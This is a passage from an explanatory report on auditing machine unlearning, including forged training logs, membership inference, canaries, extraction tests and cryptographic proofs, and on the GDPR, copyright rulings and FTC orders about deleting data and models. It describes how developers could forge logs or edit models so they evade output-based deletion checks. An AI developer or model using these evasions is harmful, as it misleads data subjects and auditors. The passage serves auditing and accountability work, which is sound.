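With σ = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 0.90 for batches of 1,000 records and 0.99 for batches of 10,000. Two large batches with no records in common will therefore usually give similar updates. Thudi and colleagues tested this on a small model that recognizes handwritten digits. They drew random batches that left out a chosen image and kept the one whose update was closest to the real update. With batches of 1,000 images, this forged update differed from the real one by only about 10⁻⁶.

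If training with or without the data could have produced the same weights, inspecting them can't establish whether the data was used. A developer could even do nothing and still meet a definition of unlearning based on similar weights. Thudi and colleagues conclude that the only auditable claim a developer can make is that it ran a particular algorithm in a way that outsiders could check. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) adds that a developer accused of training on a record could forge a log in its defence.

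Later work makes forging look harder. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured how much honest recalculations differ. For a similar digit-reading model, the difference was about 10⁻⁸ on the same type of chip, so an error of 10⁻⁶ would stand out. When a forger had to replace every record in a batch, the errors were usually at least 10,000 times larger than honest ones. But when the forger replaced one record in a batch of 100 and the model used a low-precision number format, the errors were sometimes no larger than honest ones. This exception is worrying for the newspaper because large language models typically train in low precision with large batches.

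The threshold is also hard to set. Suliman and colleagues found differences of up to 10⁻⁶ between two types of chip, so an auditor who insisted on 10⁻⁸ could reject an honest developer's log. The difference was zero on the original hardware with the software's automatic speed adjustments switched off, so an auditor with the same equipment can demand an exact match. *Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) gives conditions under which no other batch could have produced a given update, and these conditions held at every point the researchers sampled.

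Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025) prove in *The Measure of Deception* that only a tiny fraction of all possible records could stand in for a given one. They argue that a forger would need very unusual records, which an auditor could spot. Their proof treats records as points in a continuous space, which suits images better than text. The proof also doesn't help with the other newspaper's reprint. If the reprint's text is identical to the planning report's, the developer can swap one for the other in the log without any error, and the reprint will look normal.

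These replies make it harder to fake a log. They don't give an auditor a way to read a model's history from its weights.

### Testing for one record

Without a log, an outsider can try membership inference. The test begins with a score that should be higher for texts the model has trained on. One simple score compares the developer's model with a reference model that never saw the text:

score = reference model's error per token − developer's model's error per token

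If the errors on the planning report are 2.91 and 2.88, the score is 0.03. To set a threshold, the auditor scores many texts that were certainly not in the training data and chooses the value that only 1% of them exceed. The test flags any text that scores above it.

The *false positive rate*, here 1%, is the share of texts outside the training data that the test wrongly flags. The *true positive rate* is the share of training texts that it flags. Researchers also report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a random training text scores higher than a random outside text. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1.

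Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, ran one of the strongest known tests of whether a text was in a model's training data. For each attack, they trained 128 reference models, each on a random half of a pool of texts, so about half the models were trained on any given text. The test compares the target model's error on a text with the errors of the reference models that were trained on it and those that weren't. For target models with 10 million to 1 billion weights, each trained for one pass over the amount of data considered optimal for its size, the AUC (where 0.5 is chance) never reached 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model. For many texts, the chance of a correct result was close to 50%, and changing the random order of the training data could reverse the result.

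Results from newer tests are broadly similar. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) compared 18 methods across several stages of training, and the best had an AUC of 0.68. *CheckMIABench* (2026) also found limited success on the Pythia models.

Better reference models help only up to a point. In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) repeated the last 50 billion tokens of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open model, with their own documents inserted. They prepared 7,814 pairs of similar documents and inserted one from each pair, chosen at random. The published model had been trained on the same data in the same order, apart from the insertions, so it served as an almost perfect reference, which no real auditor would have.

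Even so, their main score detected 3.8% of the documents the model had seen once, at a false positive rate of 1%. A refined score detected 8.8%, and setting separate thresholds for each type of text raised that to 31.4%. Without a reference model, the AUC stayed within 0.07 of 0.5, the value for random guessing.

Repetition makes detection much easier. The test caught most research papers once the model had seen each one between four and eight times. But documents inserted in the first 4,000 updates kept at most 21% of their peak effect by the end of that stage of training. The later training that turns the model into an assistant left 89% of the average effect in place.

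### When the test finds nothing

To illustrate with invented counts, suppose a test that finds 5% of training texts at a 1% false positive rate is run on 2,000 articles, half of which are still in the model.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 articles still in the model | 50 | 950 |
| 1,000 articles removed | 10 | 990 |

Suppose that before the test, the auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that the planning report is still in the model. The test doesn't flag the report. Of the 1,940 articles that the test doesn't flag, 950 are still in the model, so the probability that the report is still there falls from 50% to 49%. The auditor has learned almost nothing, but the developer could truthfully say that its model passed a membership test.

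A flag would be more informative, because 50 of the 60 flagged articles, or 83%, are in the model. But this depends on the even split. If just one article in 101 were still in the model, about 95% of flags would be false. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports a similar loss of precision for the test that Hayes and colleagues used, and finds that the records the test flags most confidently vary between runs. The paper recommends using the scores to rank records, which seems right to me.

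### Why the comparison matters

All of this assumes that the auditor knows the false positive rate. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that for a commercial model nobody outside can know it. The rate they need is

false positive rate = Pr[test flags the report | model trained without the report]

To measure it, the newspaper would need models trained without the report but otherwise like the developer's. The newspaper has only one model and doesn't know what else that model was trained on.

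People have tried substitutes. The newspaper could measure how often the test flags articles published after the model's training data ends. But those articles mention later events, so the model may predict them less accurately for reasons unrelated to whether it was trained on them. The newspaper could instead use only articles published just before and just after that date, but the developer may have collected the newspaper's pages a year earlier, so neither group would be in the training data.

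A third approach, dataset inference, compares published articles with unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues object that publishing a text influences other texts. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" had been just as likely as "Harry Potter". A model that never trained on the novels would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because its training data includes encyclopedia pages and fan sites about him. The planning report is less well known, but the same problem applies because a blog quotes it and a forum user paraphrases it.

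Banaei and colleagues found that research papers they never inserted still became more predictable, by 0.042 per token, apparently because the model had trained on similar papers. Inserting a paper raised its predictability by only a further 0.023. An auditor who only compared the model before and after training would have wrongly concluded that it had trained on papers nobody had used.

### Testing the whole collection

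The newspaper has an advantage over the woman because it can combine weak evidence from thousands of articles. With the invented test above, about 250 of its 5,000 articles would be flagged if all were still in the model, and about 50 if none were. Chance would be unlikely to explain that difference, so finding only about 50 would be evidence that the articles were no longer in the model.

Banaei and colleagues needed 13 pairs of inserted and held-back documents to get an 80% chance of detecting that a model had trained on a collection, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. With a reference model trained in a different random order, they needed 14. With an older published version of the model, which is what an outsider might realistically have, they needed 87.

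These figures depend on having pairs of similar articles, with one from each pair chosen at random and kept off the web. Newspapers don't create such pairs. This newspaper may have some unpublished articles, but editors probably rejected them for a reason, so they may differ from the published ones.

A collection test can also miss a partial failure. Suppose the developer removed 4,900 articles but overlooked 100, which might include the planning report. The average effect would be 2% of its original size. Because the number of pairs required grows with the inverse square of the effect, the test would need 13 × 50² = 32,500 pairs instead of 13, far more than the newspaper has.

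### Canaries and watermarks

A canary is a unique made-up string that someone plants in data to detect later. It provides the missing comparison, because the newspaper can choose the string at random and knows which other strings it could have chosen.

Say the newspaper hides a random nine-digit number in each article's web page. To test a model, an auditor calculates the model's error on the real number and on 999 other random numbers. If the real one is among the ten with the lowest error, the test counts it as detected. A model that never saw the number has no reason to prefer it to the others, so it lands in the top ten about 1% of the time. In general, if the test accepts the best *k* of *N* equally likely strings,

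false positive rate ≤ k / N

This holds no matter how the developer trained the model, as long as the hidden number didn't influence anything else in the training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest using meaningless text that only a crawler is likely to read.

The same test can check whether a removal worked. Across 5,000 articles, about 50 numbers should reach the top 1% by chance. If 250 did before the removal and 50 do afterwards, little trace of the numbers remains in the model. The auditor needs the model's token probabilities, which many public products don't provide.

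Canaries have practical weaknesses. The newspaper has to plant them before the developer collects the pages, so it can't use them to check articles already in the model. Software that cleans web pages may discard hidden text and keep the article. A developer that recognises the canaries could remove only those, so the newspaper should keep at least some of them secret. A number that appeared once in the training data may be undetectable even before any removal. Using one number on all 5,000 pages would make it much easier to detect, but the newspaper couldn't use it to check whether a particular article had been removed.

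A watermark spreads the signal through the text. The publisher uses a secret key to divide words into "green" and "red" lists and slightly favours the green ones. A model trained on this text may pick up the same preference. According to Zhang and colleagues, researchers can detect the preference with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text is watermarked. The newspaper makes up 0.00004% of the corpus, so this method won't work for it. Its reporters also may not want their word choices changed.

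### Trying to extract the text

An auditor can also give the model the opening of an article and check whether it continues with the original text. If the model reproduces 50 tokens of unusual prose word for word, coincidence isn't a plausible explanation. This is the clearest evidence that a removal has failed, and judges can understand it without statistics. It may not identify the source, since the model could have learned the same words from a reprint.

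Failure to extract a text is much weaker evidence that it has been removed, because a model can retain detectable traces of a text that it almost never reproduces. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that their test flagged most strongly as training data in one model, of which 713 were in the training data. They could not extract any of them with meaningful probability. Extracting even the easiest would have taken more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

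For the woman, extraction is still the most relevant test, because she wants to know whether the product gives out her address. An auditor can check by asking for it in many ways. The auditor has to test the compressed version that customers use, since rounding the weights can undo an edit.

### Comparison with a retrained model

A developer that edits its weights can ask for a stricter test that compares the edited model with one retrained without the data. In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) used retraining to check whether membership tests themselves work. They fine-tuned small models on 1,000 records and then removed 200. If a model retrained without those 200 records fails a membership test, the test is faulty.

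On a collection of book excerpts, the retrained model had an AUC of 0.257, far from the 0.5 that supposedly indicates forgetting. The comparison excerpts came from a different kind of book than the removed ones. When the researchers replaced them with unused excerpts from the same pool as the removed ones, the AUC rose to 0.523. They made this change after seeing the problem, and for only one combination of model and data, but it shows how easily a poor comparison can lead to the wrong conclusion, either that data remains or that it has been removed.

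They then judged edited models on another collection, where the retrained model did pass. An edited model had to meet three conditions at once:

- its membership AUC lay between 0.45 and 0.55;
- its error on the removed records had moved at least half as far as retraining would move it, while its error on the kept records had moved no more than a fifth of that distance;
- its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen by no more than 10%.

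No version of gradient ascent, NPO or a third method passed the full test. Some versions passed the membership condition alone, because the edit had damaged the whole model and made removed and kept records equally hard to recognise. The researchers chose the limits of 0.45 and 0.55 themselves, and some versions might pass a slightly looser standard.

Fully retraining the model would cost $7.4 million in the newspaper's case, and a developer that had a retrained model could use it instead of an edited one. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining for a few representative requests to validate the test, then using the test on cheaper edits. This is reasonable for fine-tuning, but they don't claim that it works for pretraining on unknown data.

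The tests an auditor can run also depend on their access. An auditor with only the edited model can measure its outputs. With the original model too, they can measure how the edit changed each record's score, and full access to the weights allows more tests. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) found models that pass output tests while their internal activity still carries information about the removed data. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) constructed two attacks that evade output-based checks.

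More access creates a privacy problem, because comparing the old and new models can reveal which records somebody asked to remove. *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026) tested eleven methods and found none that combined forgetting, usefulness, privacy and evidence a user could verify. It proposes deliberately training into the model a difference between removed and kept records that auditors can measure but that is hidden from ordinary users. This difference would show that the developer had treated the removed records specially, but not that their influence had gone.

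Some removal methods come with a mathematical guarantee, such as the (ε, δ) standard. *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms* (2026) tests for false guarantees by experiment. In the earlier example with ε = 0.1, a method that met the standard would produce a model that can output the woman's address in at most about 12% of runs. An auditor who ran the method 1,000 times and found 300 such models could reject the claim. Finding 110 would not prove the claim, because the method might still violate the standard on some other property of the model. The auditor also needs to know the training method, the order of the data and the starting weights. Most methods with such guarantees assume a simpler training problem than that of a language model.

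### Evidence about the process

If inspecting the weights can't show which data they were trained on, the developer has to prove what it did in some other way. The basic document is a manifest, a list of every record in the training data with a hash of each. The developer can sort the hashes, combine them in pairs, then combine the results in pairs until one hash remains. It publishes that last hash before training. Later, to show that the planning report isn't on the list, it reveals the two neighbouring entries that the report's hash would fall between. For a list of 10 billion records, an outsider can check each neighbour with about 34 hashes, without seeing the rest of the list.

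This proves only that one exact text is missing from one list. The list may include a slightly altered copy, and the developer might have trained on data that isn't on the list.

A replay log connects the list to the weights, because an auditor can use the log to repeat the training. Abdullah X first checked that a replay with nothing removed reproduced the original model exactly, and also hashed the training plan, the log and the prepared data. A developer that gives such hashes to an outside party during training can't secretly rewrite the log when someone withdraws consent years later. This would prevent the forging that Thudi and colleagues describe, at least for the original run.

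The auditor doesn't have to repeat everything. Suppose a developer claims to have retrained without the newspaper but used all 5,000 articles and forged the log. With 4 million tokens per batch, a corpus of 10 trillion tokens takes 2.5 million updates, and the articles affect at most 5,000 of them, or 0.2%. If the auditor checks *m* random updates, the chance of missing every forged one is

(1 − 0.002)^m

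About 1,500 checks bring this below 5%. They would use only 0.06% of the full run's computing power and cost about $4,400, but the developer must have saved the weights needed to start each check. The method works only if the auditor can recognise a forged update, and it cannot realistically help the woman, because her report affects just one update in 2.5 million.

Secure hardware could replace some of this checking. A chip runs the training program in an isolated area and signs a statement containing hashes of the program and the data. An outsider can then check the statement through a procedure called remote attestation. Lin and colleagues point out that such protection relies on this procedure and on the integrity of the hardware. The auditor has to trust the chip's manufacturer. The statement covers only that run on those chips, so it can't rule out that the developer trained another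 model elsewhere.

Cryptographic proofs would remove the need to trust the hardware. The developer would publish a short proof that the weights came from running a stated program on the data in the manifest, and anyone could verify it without seeing the data. Thudi and colleagues recommended this approach, which they call verifiable computation. However, producing a proof takes far more computation than the calculation it covers. If it took only 100 times as much, a proof for the $7.4 million training run would cost $740 million. Proofs about the manifest, or about training a small adapter, look much more realistic. In November 2026, *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* still described the field as lacking a verification method that is both accurate and broadly applicable.

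### What a deletion receipt proves

Many systems issue a signed receipt after a deletion. The signature proves who issued the receipt and that nobody has altered it since, but not that the receipt is accurate. No signature could show that a backup, a laptop or a partner's server holds no other copy. Xu and colleagues similarly point out that an acknowledgement from a partner doesn't establish that the partner removed anything. They would also treat a claim as unsupported when a check is missing, which is a useful rule for reading a developer's report.

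A receipt still has some value, because if the newspaper later finds its articles in a partner's index, the partner can't deny having said it deleted them.

### Checking the index and the agent's memory

A retrieval index is easier to audit than weights if the auditor can see the files. A customer can search for the planning report, or for a canary in its text, and any match proves that deletion failed. If nothing comes up, the data may still be stored, so an auditor has to look for the text and its embeddings on disk, in every replica and in the backups. One practical test is to add a dummy article, delete it through the normal procedure and see what remains, which avoids exposing anyone's real data to the auditor.

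When checking agent memory, the auditor has to distinguish what the agent's own search finds from what the surviving records could still reveal. Lin and colleagues warn that an agent that doesn't use a memory may still retain what it learned from it. They recommend also checking items derived from the memory, and testing again after someone restores a backup or the agent writes new memories. The woman can't do any of these checks herself because the customer controls the account.

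| Store | Claim | Evidence needed | Who must grant access | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | The model no longer recites the articles | Many extraction attempts on the version customers use | Nobody, if the product is public | Influence that doesn't appear as copied text |
| Weights | The model behaves like one trained without them | Several tests that a retrained model passes | The developer, for the old, new and retrained models | Differences that the tests don't measure |
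| Weights | The developer retrained without them | A manifest and log with hashes lodged in advance, and repeated updates | The developer and whoever runs its chips | Reworded copies in the data; other training runs |
| Retrieval index | Searches don't return the articles | Searches for their text and canaries | Any customer | Contents left on disk or in backups |
| Retrieval index | The contents have gone from storage | Inspection of files, replicas and backups, and of key destruction | The developer and its hosting company | Copies that someone took earlier |
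| Agent memory | The agent doesn't use the article | Questions to this agent and to a matched one that never read it | The account holder | Records that the agent's search missed |
| Agent memory | Everything written from it has gone | Complete lineage, a search of the stored files and a test of the surviving records | The account holder and the memory provider | Unrecorded links; other messages that reveal the same fact |
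| A partner's copy | The partner deleted it | A signed receipt and an inspection | The partner, usually under a contract | Whether another copy exists |

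## What the law requires and what companies promise

How much the developer legally has to remove differs for the woman and the newspaper. The woman can use data protection law, but that law protects only living people, so the newspaper has to rely on its contract and on copyright.

### Consent, erasure and objection

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law, and the UK kept a very similar version when it left. Most of the law's duties fall on the controller, meaning whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A controller needs a legal basis for each use. One is consent, and another is legitimate interests, which allows a controller to use data without asking permission.

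Under Article 7(3), a person can withdraw consent at any time, and the controller must make withdrawing consent as easy as giving it. But withdrawal "shall not affect the lawfulness of processing based on consent before its withdrawal". If a user agrees in March that a developer may train on their chats and withdraws in June, a training run in April remains lawful. From June, the developer needs another legal basis for anything more it does with the chats, including storing them.

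Article 17 of the GDPR, the right to erasure or "right to be forgotten", covers only requests that fit one of six grounds. For example, a controller must erase data that it no longer needs or has used unlawfully. If a person withdraws consent, the controller must erase the data only if it has no other legal basis for using it. It can also refuse a request if it needs the data for freedom of expression or legal claims, among other exceptions.

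Most people whose words are in a training set never consented to that use. Private organisations that scrape the web for training often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis instead, according to the draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the EU's national regulators agree common positions. This basis has three conditions: the interest must be legitimate, the developer must need the personal data to pursue it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it.

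Those people can object under Article 21 on grounds relating to their own situation. The controller then has to stop using the data unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests, or it needs the data for legal claims. A successful objection is also a ground for erasure under Article 17. While the controller is deciding, the person can require it to store the data without using it.

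Objections also matter before training. Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, a law firm's note on the draft, lists opt-out tools and measures against memorisation among the safeguards that make a developer more likely to pass the third condition. An opt-out form may therefore help make the training lawful.

Under Article 19, a controller that erases data must tell everyone it disclosed the data to about the erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If the person the data is about asks, the controller must also name those recipients.

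If a developer cannot tell which of its data concerns a particular person, Article 11 suspends several of that person's rights, including erasure, until the person supplies enough information to identify the data. It does not suspend the right to object.

### What the Digital Omnibus would change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. One new article would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interests as a legal basis for developing and operating AI, unless another law requires consent. In return, people would get an unconditional right to object. The woman would no longer have to give reasons, and the developer could no longer refuse by arguing that its own grounds were compelling. The proposal does not specify how an objection would affect a finished model.

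A second change concerns special category data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which the GDPR generally prohibits using. Developers who train on web pages collect such data by accident. Jameson, in *Mind the gap*, points out that no exception fits model development neatly. Under the EDPB's draft, some collection would fall outside the ban if the developer didn't intend it, takes steps to prevent the data from spreading, and meets other conditions.

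Under the Commission's text, a developer that found special category data in a dataset or model would have to remove it. If removal took disproportionate effort, the developer would instead have to keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

None of this was law on 21 September 2026, when The Irish Times published *Artificial intelligence data ‘land grab’ looms amid proposed digital changes*. In it, the privacy campaigner Max Schrems warned that anything people had ever entered into digital systems would become "fair game" for AI companies.

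### Do weights contain personal data?

The GDPR covers only personal data, so people have a right to erase something from a model's weights only if the weights contain personal data. The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) is the country's data protection regulator. Its *Generative AI fourth call for evidence* lists training data, fine-tuning data, outputs and users' queries as places where people's rights apply, but does not list the weights.

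Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that a language model contains no personal data, because it stores fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them, none of which identifies anybody. On this view, storing a model is not processing personal data, and nobody can demand erasure from it. People keep their rights over the inputs and outputs of the product built around the model. The authority also concluded that unlawful training would not by itself make using the finished model unlawful.

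The EDPB took a different view that December, in Opinion 28/2024, after Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) had asked for a common position. The DPC's first question was when a model counts as anonymous (Data Protection Commission, 2024). The EDPB answered that regulators have to decide case by case. A model trained on personal data is anonymous only if two risks are both insignificant: that somebody could extract personal data from the model itself, and that a user could obtain it through ordinary questions, even by accident.

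Hamburg's argument depends on the form in which a model stores text, while the EDPB's test depends on what people can extract from the model. The EDPB's test fits the technical evidence better, because models do reproduce some of their training texts word for word. If a model outputs someone's address, it matters little to that person that the weights stored it as probabilities. But a model that a developer has edited to pass the test may not keep passing it, since a better extraction method, or rounding the weights to 4 bits, could bring the data back.

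Opinion 28/2024 also covers models trained unlawfully. Regulators may impose a fine or order the developer to erase part of the dataset. If that isn't possible, they may order the developer to erase the whole dataset or the model itself, provided the order is proportionate. If the finished model is anonymous, however, the GDPR does not apply to its later use.

Later guidance has mostly covered how to handle models that fail the test. In February 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, advised developers to retrain where they reasonably could, and suggested retraining periodically so that one run could cover many requests. Where retraining would be disproportionate, it accepted filters if developers could show they were robust. Since January 2025, the definition of personal information in California's privacy statute has recognised that such information can exist in AI systems capable of outputting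 it.

PPC Land's *EDPB blocks AI firms from using consent as an excuse to scrape* reports that the EDPB adopted guidelines on anonymisation in July 2026, at the same session as its draft on scraping. Malta's regulator, the IDPC, explains that whether data counts as anonymous may vary from one entity to another. If so, the same weights could count as personal data for a company that can extract names from them and as anonymous for one that can't.

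In its scraping draft, the EDPB admits that models cannot easily unlearn what they have learned today. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) welcomes the admission but objects that the EDPB's requirements do not always reflect it. Law firm Baker McKenzie mentions output filters and restrictions on prompts in its discussion of the draft.

The ICO has been less willing to treat filters as enough. Its *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models* records that developers told its consultation that retraining a model to erase one person's influence was impractical, and that they should handle erasure in the application. The ICO replied that a filter does not delete data from the model, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publish outcome report on AI consultation series*. That is plainly true technically, but it doesn't settle what a developer must do if it can't delete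 the data at a reasonable cost.

Article 17 of the GDPR has no general exception for a controller whose own copy of the data is expensive to erase. Cost is a factor when a controller has made data public and must inform others who are using it, and Article 19 excuses a controller from notifying recipients of an erasure if doing so would take disproportionate effort. Regulators who accept a filter instead of erasure are relying on broader ideas of proportionality, and a court could disagree with them.

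### What regulators have obtained so far

On 8 October 2026 the ICO announced that ten developers had changed their practices or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. The ICO had chosen 11 companies based on legal risk, share of the UK market and use of riskier training data (Stan, 2026, *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*). It paused its work on the eleventh, xAI, when it opened a formal investigation into the company's chatbot, Grok.

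The commitments include clearer information, better ways for people to use their rights, and tougher assessments of safeguards. For example, Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course* reports that Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products, to explain its different purposes for using personal data in model development. It also reports that Apple said it would add details of its training purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents and to its written case for relying on legitimate interests.

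These changes may help the woman find the right form, but neither example involves removing anything from trained weights. *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the ICO accepts this as an open problem and acknowledges that current training practices make compliance technically difficult. The ICO is raising these "boundaries of the law" with the government. *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO also expects developers to enable people to exercise their rights and to show that their safeguards materially reduce risk.

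Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission, has more direct influence in the EU because many large technology companies have their European headquarters there. Between 2021 and 2025 it dealt with companies over about 180 AI products and services, and most of these cases ended in recommendations (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Its September report, *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026), has a separate chapter on the right to object but none on erasure. That fits the regulator's focus on legitimate interests, under which people usually have to object before they can have their data erased.

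The regulator's most concrete result came on 4 December 2026, when its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) announced that several companies had committed not to train models on private messages that their AI agents could reach, for instance through a user's email account. The companies had planned such training, which the regulator considers a breach of the GDPR, partly because the people writing to the agent's user are unlikely to know that the agent exists. The statement also reminds people that they can opt out of model training.

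The companies made this commitment before any training, so the messages will never reach the weights and nobody will have to remove them. If the woman had emailed the customer, the commitment would protect that message, but it doesn't cover an article that a developer has already used.

### Is a model a copy?

The dispute about weights also arises in copyright law, where courts in Munich and London reached opposite results within a week of each other in November 2025.

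GEMA, which collects royalties for German songwriters, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known songs. Simple prompts had made ChatGPT produce large parts of them. OpenAI argued that its models store no particular texts, only what they have learned from their training data as a whole, and that users were responsible for the outputs. The Munich Regional Court disagreed. It found that the models had memorised the lyrics, because the matching passages were too long and too close to the originals to be a coincidence. A copy can take any form under German and EU law, so the memorised lyrics counted as copies even though they were stored as probabilities spread across the weights.

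OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them by computer. The court accepted that the exception could cover copies made while preparing training data, but not lasting copies inside a model. It held OpenAI responsible for the outputs too, and refused its request for six months to comply. OpenAI said it disagreed with the ruling, which was open to appeal.

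The picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over its image generator, Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim about training during the trial because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in the UK. It argued instead that the finished model was an "infringing copy" that Stability had imported. The judge accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an infringing copy, but she found that this model "does not store or reproduce any Copyright Works", so it wasn't an infringing copy. In December 2025 she gave Getty permission to appeal on this point.

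The two judgments conflict less than their results suggest. In the Munich case, the model reproduced song lyrics almost word for word. In the London case, the evidence before the judge was that the model had learned from pictures without storing them. A developer might lose in both courts if its model recited the newspaper's articles, and might win in both if the model had only learned from them how planning disputes work. Judges will probably have to consider each text separately, which favours a publisher that can get the model to reproduce its text.

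### Orders to delete models

US regulators have gone further than European ones and made companies destroy models. Everalbum, which ran a photo storage app, promised to delete the photos of users who deactivated their accounts but kept them. It also used customers' photos to develop facial recognition. In a 2021 settlement, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, required Everalbum to delete the retained photos and any models or algorithms developed with users' photos. The FTC made similar demands of WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that collected children's data without proper parental consent, and of the pharmacy chain Rite Aid over facial recognition in its shops.

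Copyright settlements have been more limited. In June 2025 a US judge ruled that Anthropic's training on books was fair use, but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay authors and publishers $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files, but it did not have to destroy or retrain a model.

Later that year, Warner Music's settlement with Suno, a company whose AI generates songs, did affect the models themselves. The companies announced that Suno would retire its existing models in 2026, when it launched new ones trained on licensed music.

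| Case | Complaint | What happened to the data | What happened to the models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum, 2021 | Kept photos it had promised to delete; misled users about facial recognition | Deletion | Deletion |
| WW, 2022 | Collected children's data without proper consent | Deletion | Deletion |
| Rite Aid, 2023 | Used facial recognition without reasonable safeguards | Deletion | Deletion, including by third parties |
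| Anthropic and authors, 2025 | Downloaded pirated books | Destruction of the pirated files | No change |
| Suno and Warner Music, 2025 | Trained on recordings without a licence | Terms not public | Retirement once licensed models replace them |

Everalbum is the closest of these cases to a withdrawal of consent, because the company broke a promise about what would happen when people left. All three FTC cases concerned data that a company had collected or kept improperly, and models far smaller and cheaper than a modern language model. They give little support to a source who agreed to training and later changed their mind. The authors' settlement doesn't fit the newspaper's case either, because it was for piracy and the newspaper had granted a licence. If it did apply, $3,000 for each of the newspaper's 5,000 articles would come to $15 million, about twice the cost of retraining.

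A court could still order a company to destroy a model. US copyright law allows a judge to order the destruction of infringing copies. In its 2023 complaint against OpenAI, *The New York Times* asked for the destruction of every model and training set that incorporated its work. A judge would first have to accept that the model is, or contains, an infringing copy.

### When a court forbids deletion

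The same lawsuit temporarily prevented OpenAI from deleting the conversations of many people who were not involved in it. OpenAI normally removes deleted ChatGPT conversations within 30 days. The news organisations suing it wanted to look for users who had obtained their articles through ChatGPT, and feared that the evidence was disappearing. On 13 May 2025 a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including those that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws required it to delete.

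The order covered consumer accounts and most business use of OpenAI's models through its programming interface. It didn't cover ChatGPT Enterprise or customers whose agreements said OpenAI would store nothing. OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but it had to keep the logs it had already set aside. In November the judge ordered it to give the news organisations a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed.

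This kind of duty is called a legal hold. In the US it can begin before a court order, because a company that expects a lawsuit has to keep relevant evidence. The GDPR partly allows for this, since a controller can refuse to erase data it needs for legal claims. Its separate exception for legal obligations covers only duties under EU or member state law, so a US order would not qualify for it.

If the newspaper threatens to sue, the developer may have to keep the 5,000 articles, the training logs and the old weights as evidence, so the threat could delay the deletion the newspaper wants. The developer can still stop using them by moving them to a sealed store that neither the product nor any training run can reach. But it can't truthfully report that it has deleted everything until the dispute is over.

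### What companies promise about trained models

In their policies, developers promise less than most people would expect from the word "delete". OpenAI has told users on its help pages that once they opt out, "new conversations will not be used to train our models". Meta told Europeans who objected to AI training in 2024 that an accepted objection would be "applied going forward". LinkedIn and Anthropic say more explicitly that changing settings doesn't affect models they have already trained.

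Deleting a chat may not remove every stored copy. Google has warned in its Gemini privacy notice that conversations selected for human review stay on its systems for up to three years after the user deletes them, though it disconnects them from the user's account first.

Companies usually offer to suppress information about people who appear in a model's answers. In its 2024 European privacy policy, OpenAI admitted that it might not be able to correct every false statement about a person because of how its models work. It offered instead to remove their personal information "from ChatGPT's output".

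These policies are useful evidence against a company that breaks them, as they were in the Everalbum case, but they can't reduce anyone's legal rights. If the GDPR entitles a person to erasure, a developer must comply even if it has announced that its opt-out isn't retroactive.

### The newspaper's claim

The newspaper should start with its contract. If the licence requires the developer to retrain or retire its model after termination, the newspaper can enforce that term without proving that a model is a copy. A clause that requires deleting "the content" is less clear, because the developer will argue that the weights contain none.

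If the contract doesn't cover this, copyright law applies differently to each of the three stores. The index holds ordinary copies of the articles, so the developer needs permission to keep using them and will normally have to remove them once the licence ends. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the newspaper could object to the weights containing any article that the model can recite, even though the training was lawful. Under the London court's reasoning, copyright law would not require changes to a model that stores none of the articles. Copyright probably doesn't cover the agent's note, since it protects the newspaper's wording and not the facts about the hearing.

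An opt-out from crawling mainly affects future data collection. EU copyright law allows commercial text and data mining of works that people can lawfully access, unless the owner has reserved its rights, for instance in a file that software can read. The EDPB's draft also suggests that developers exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, as a way to collect less personal data. Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reports that this advice covers robots.txt, a similar file called ai.txt, and CAPTCHAs. Neither the copyright rule nor the draft advice requires a developer to undo training that it lawfully completed before the opt-out appeared.

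### The woman's claim

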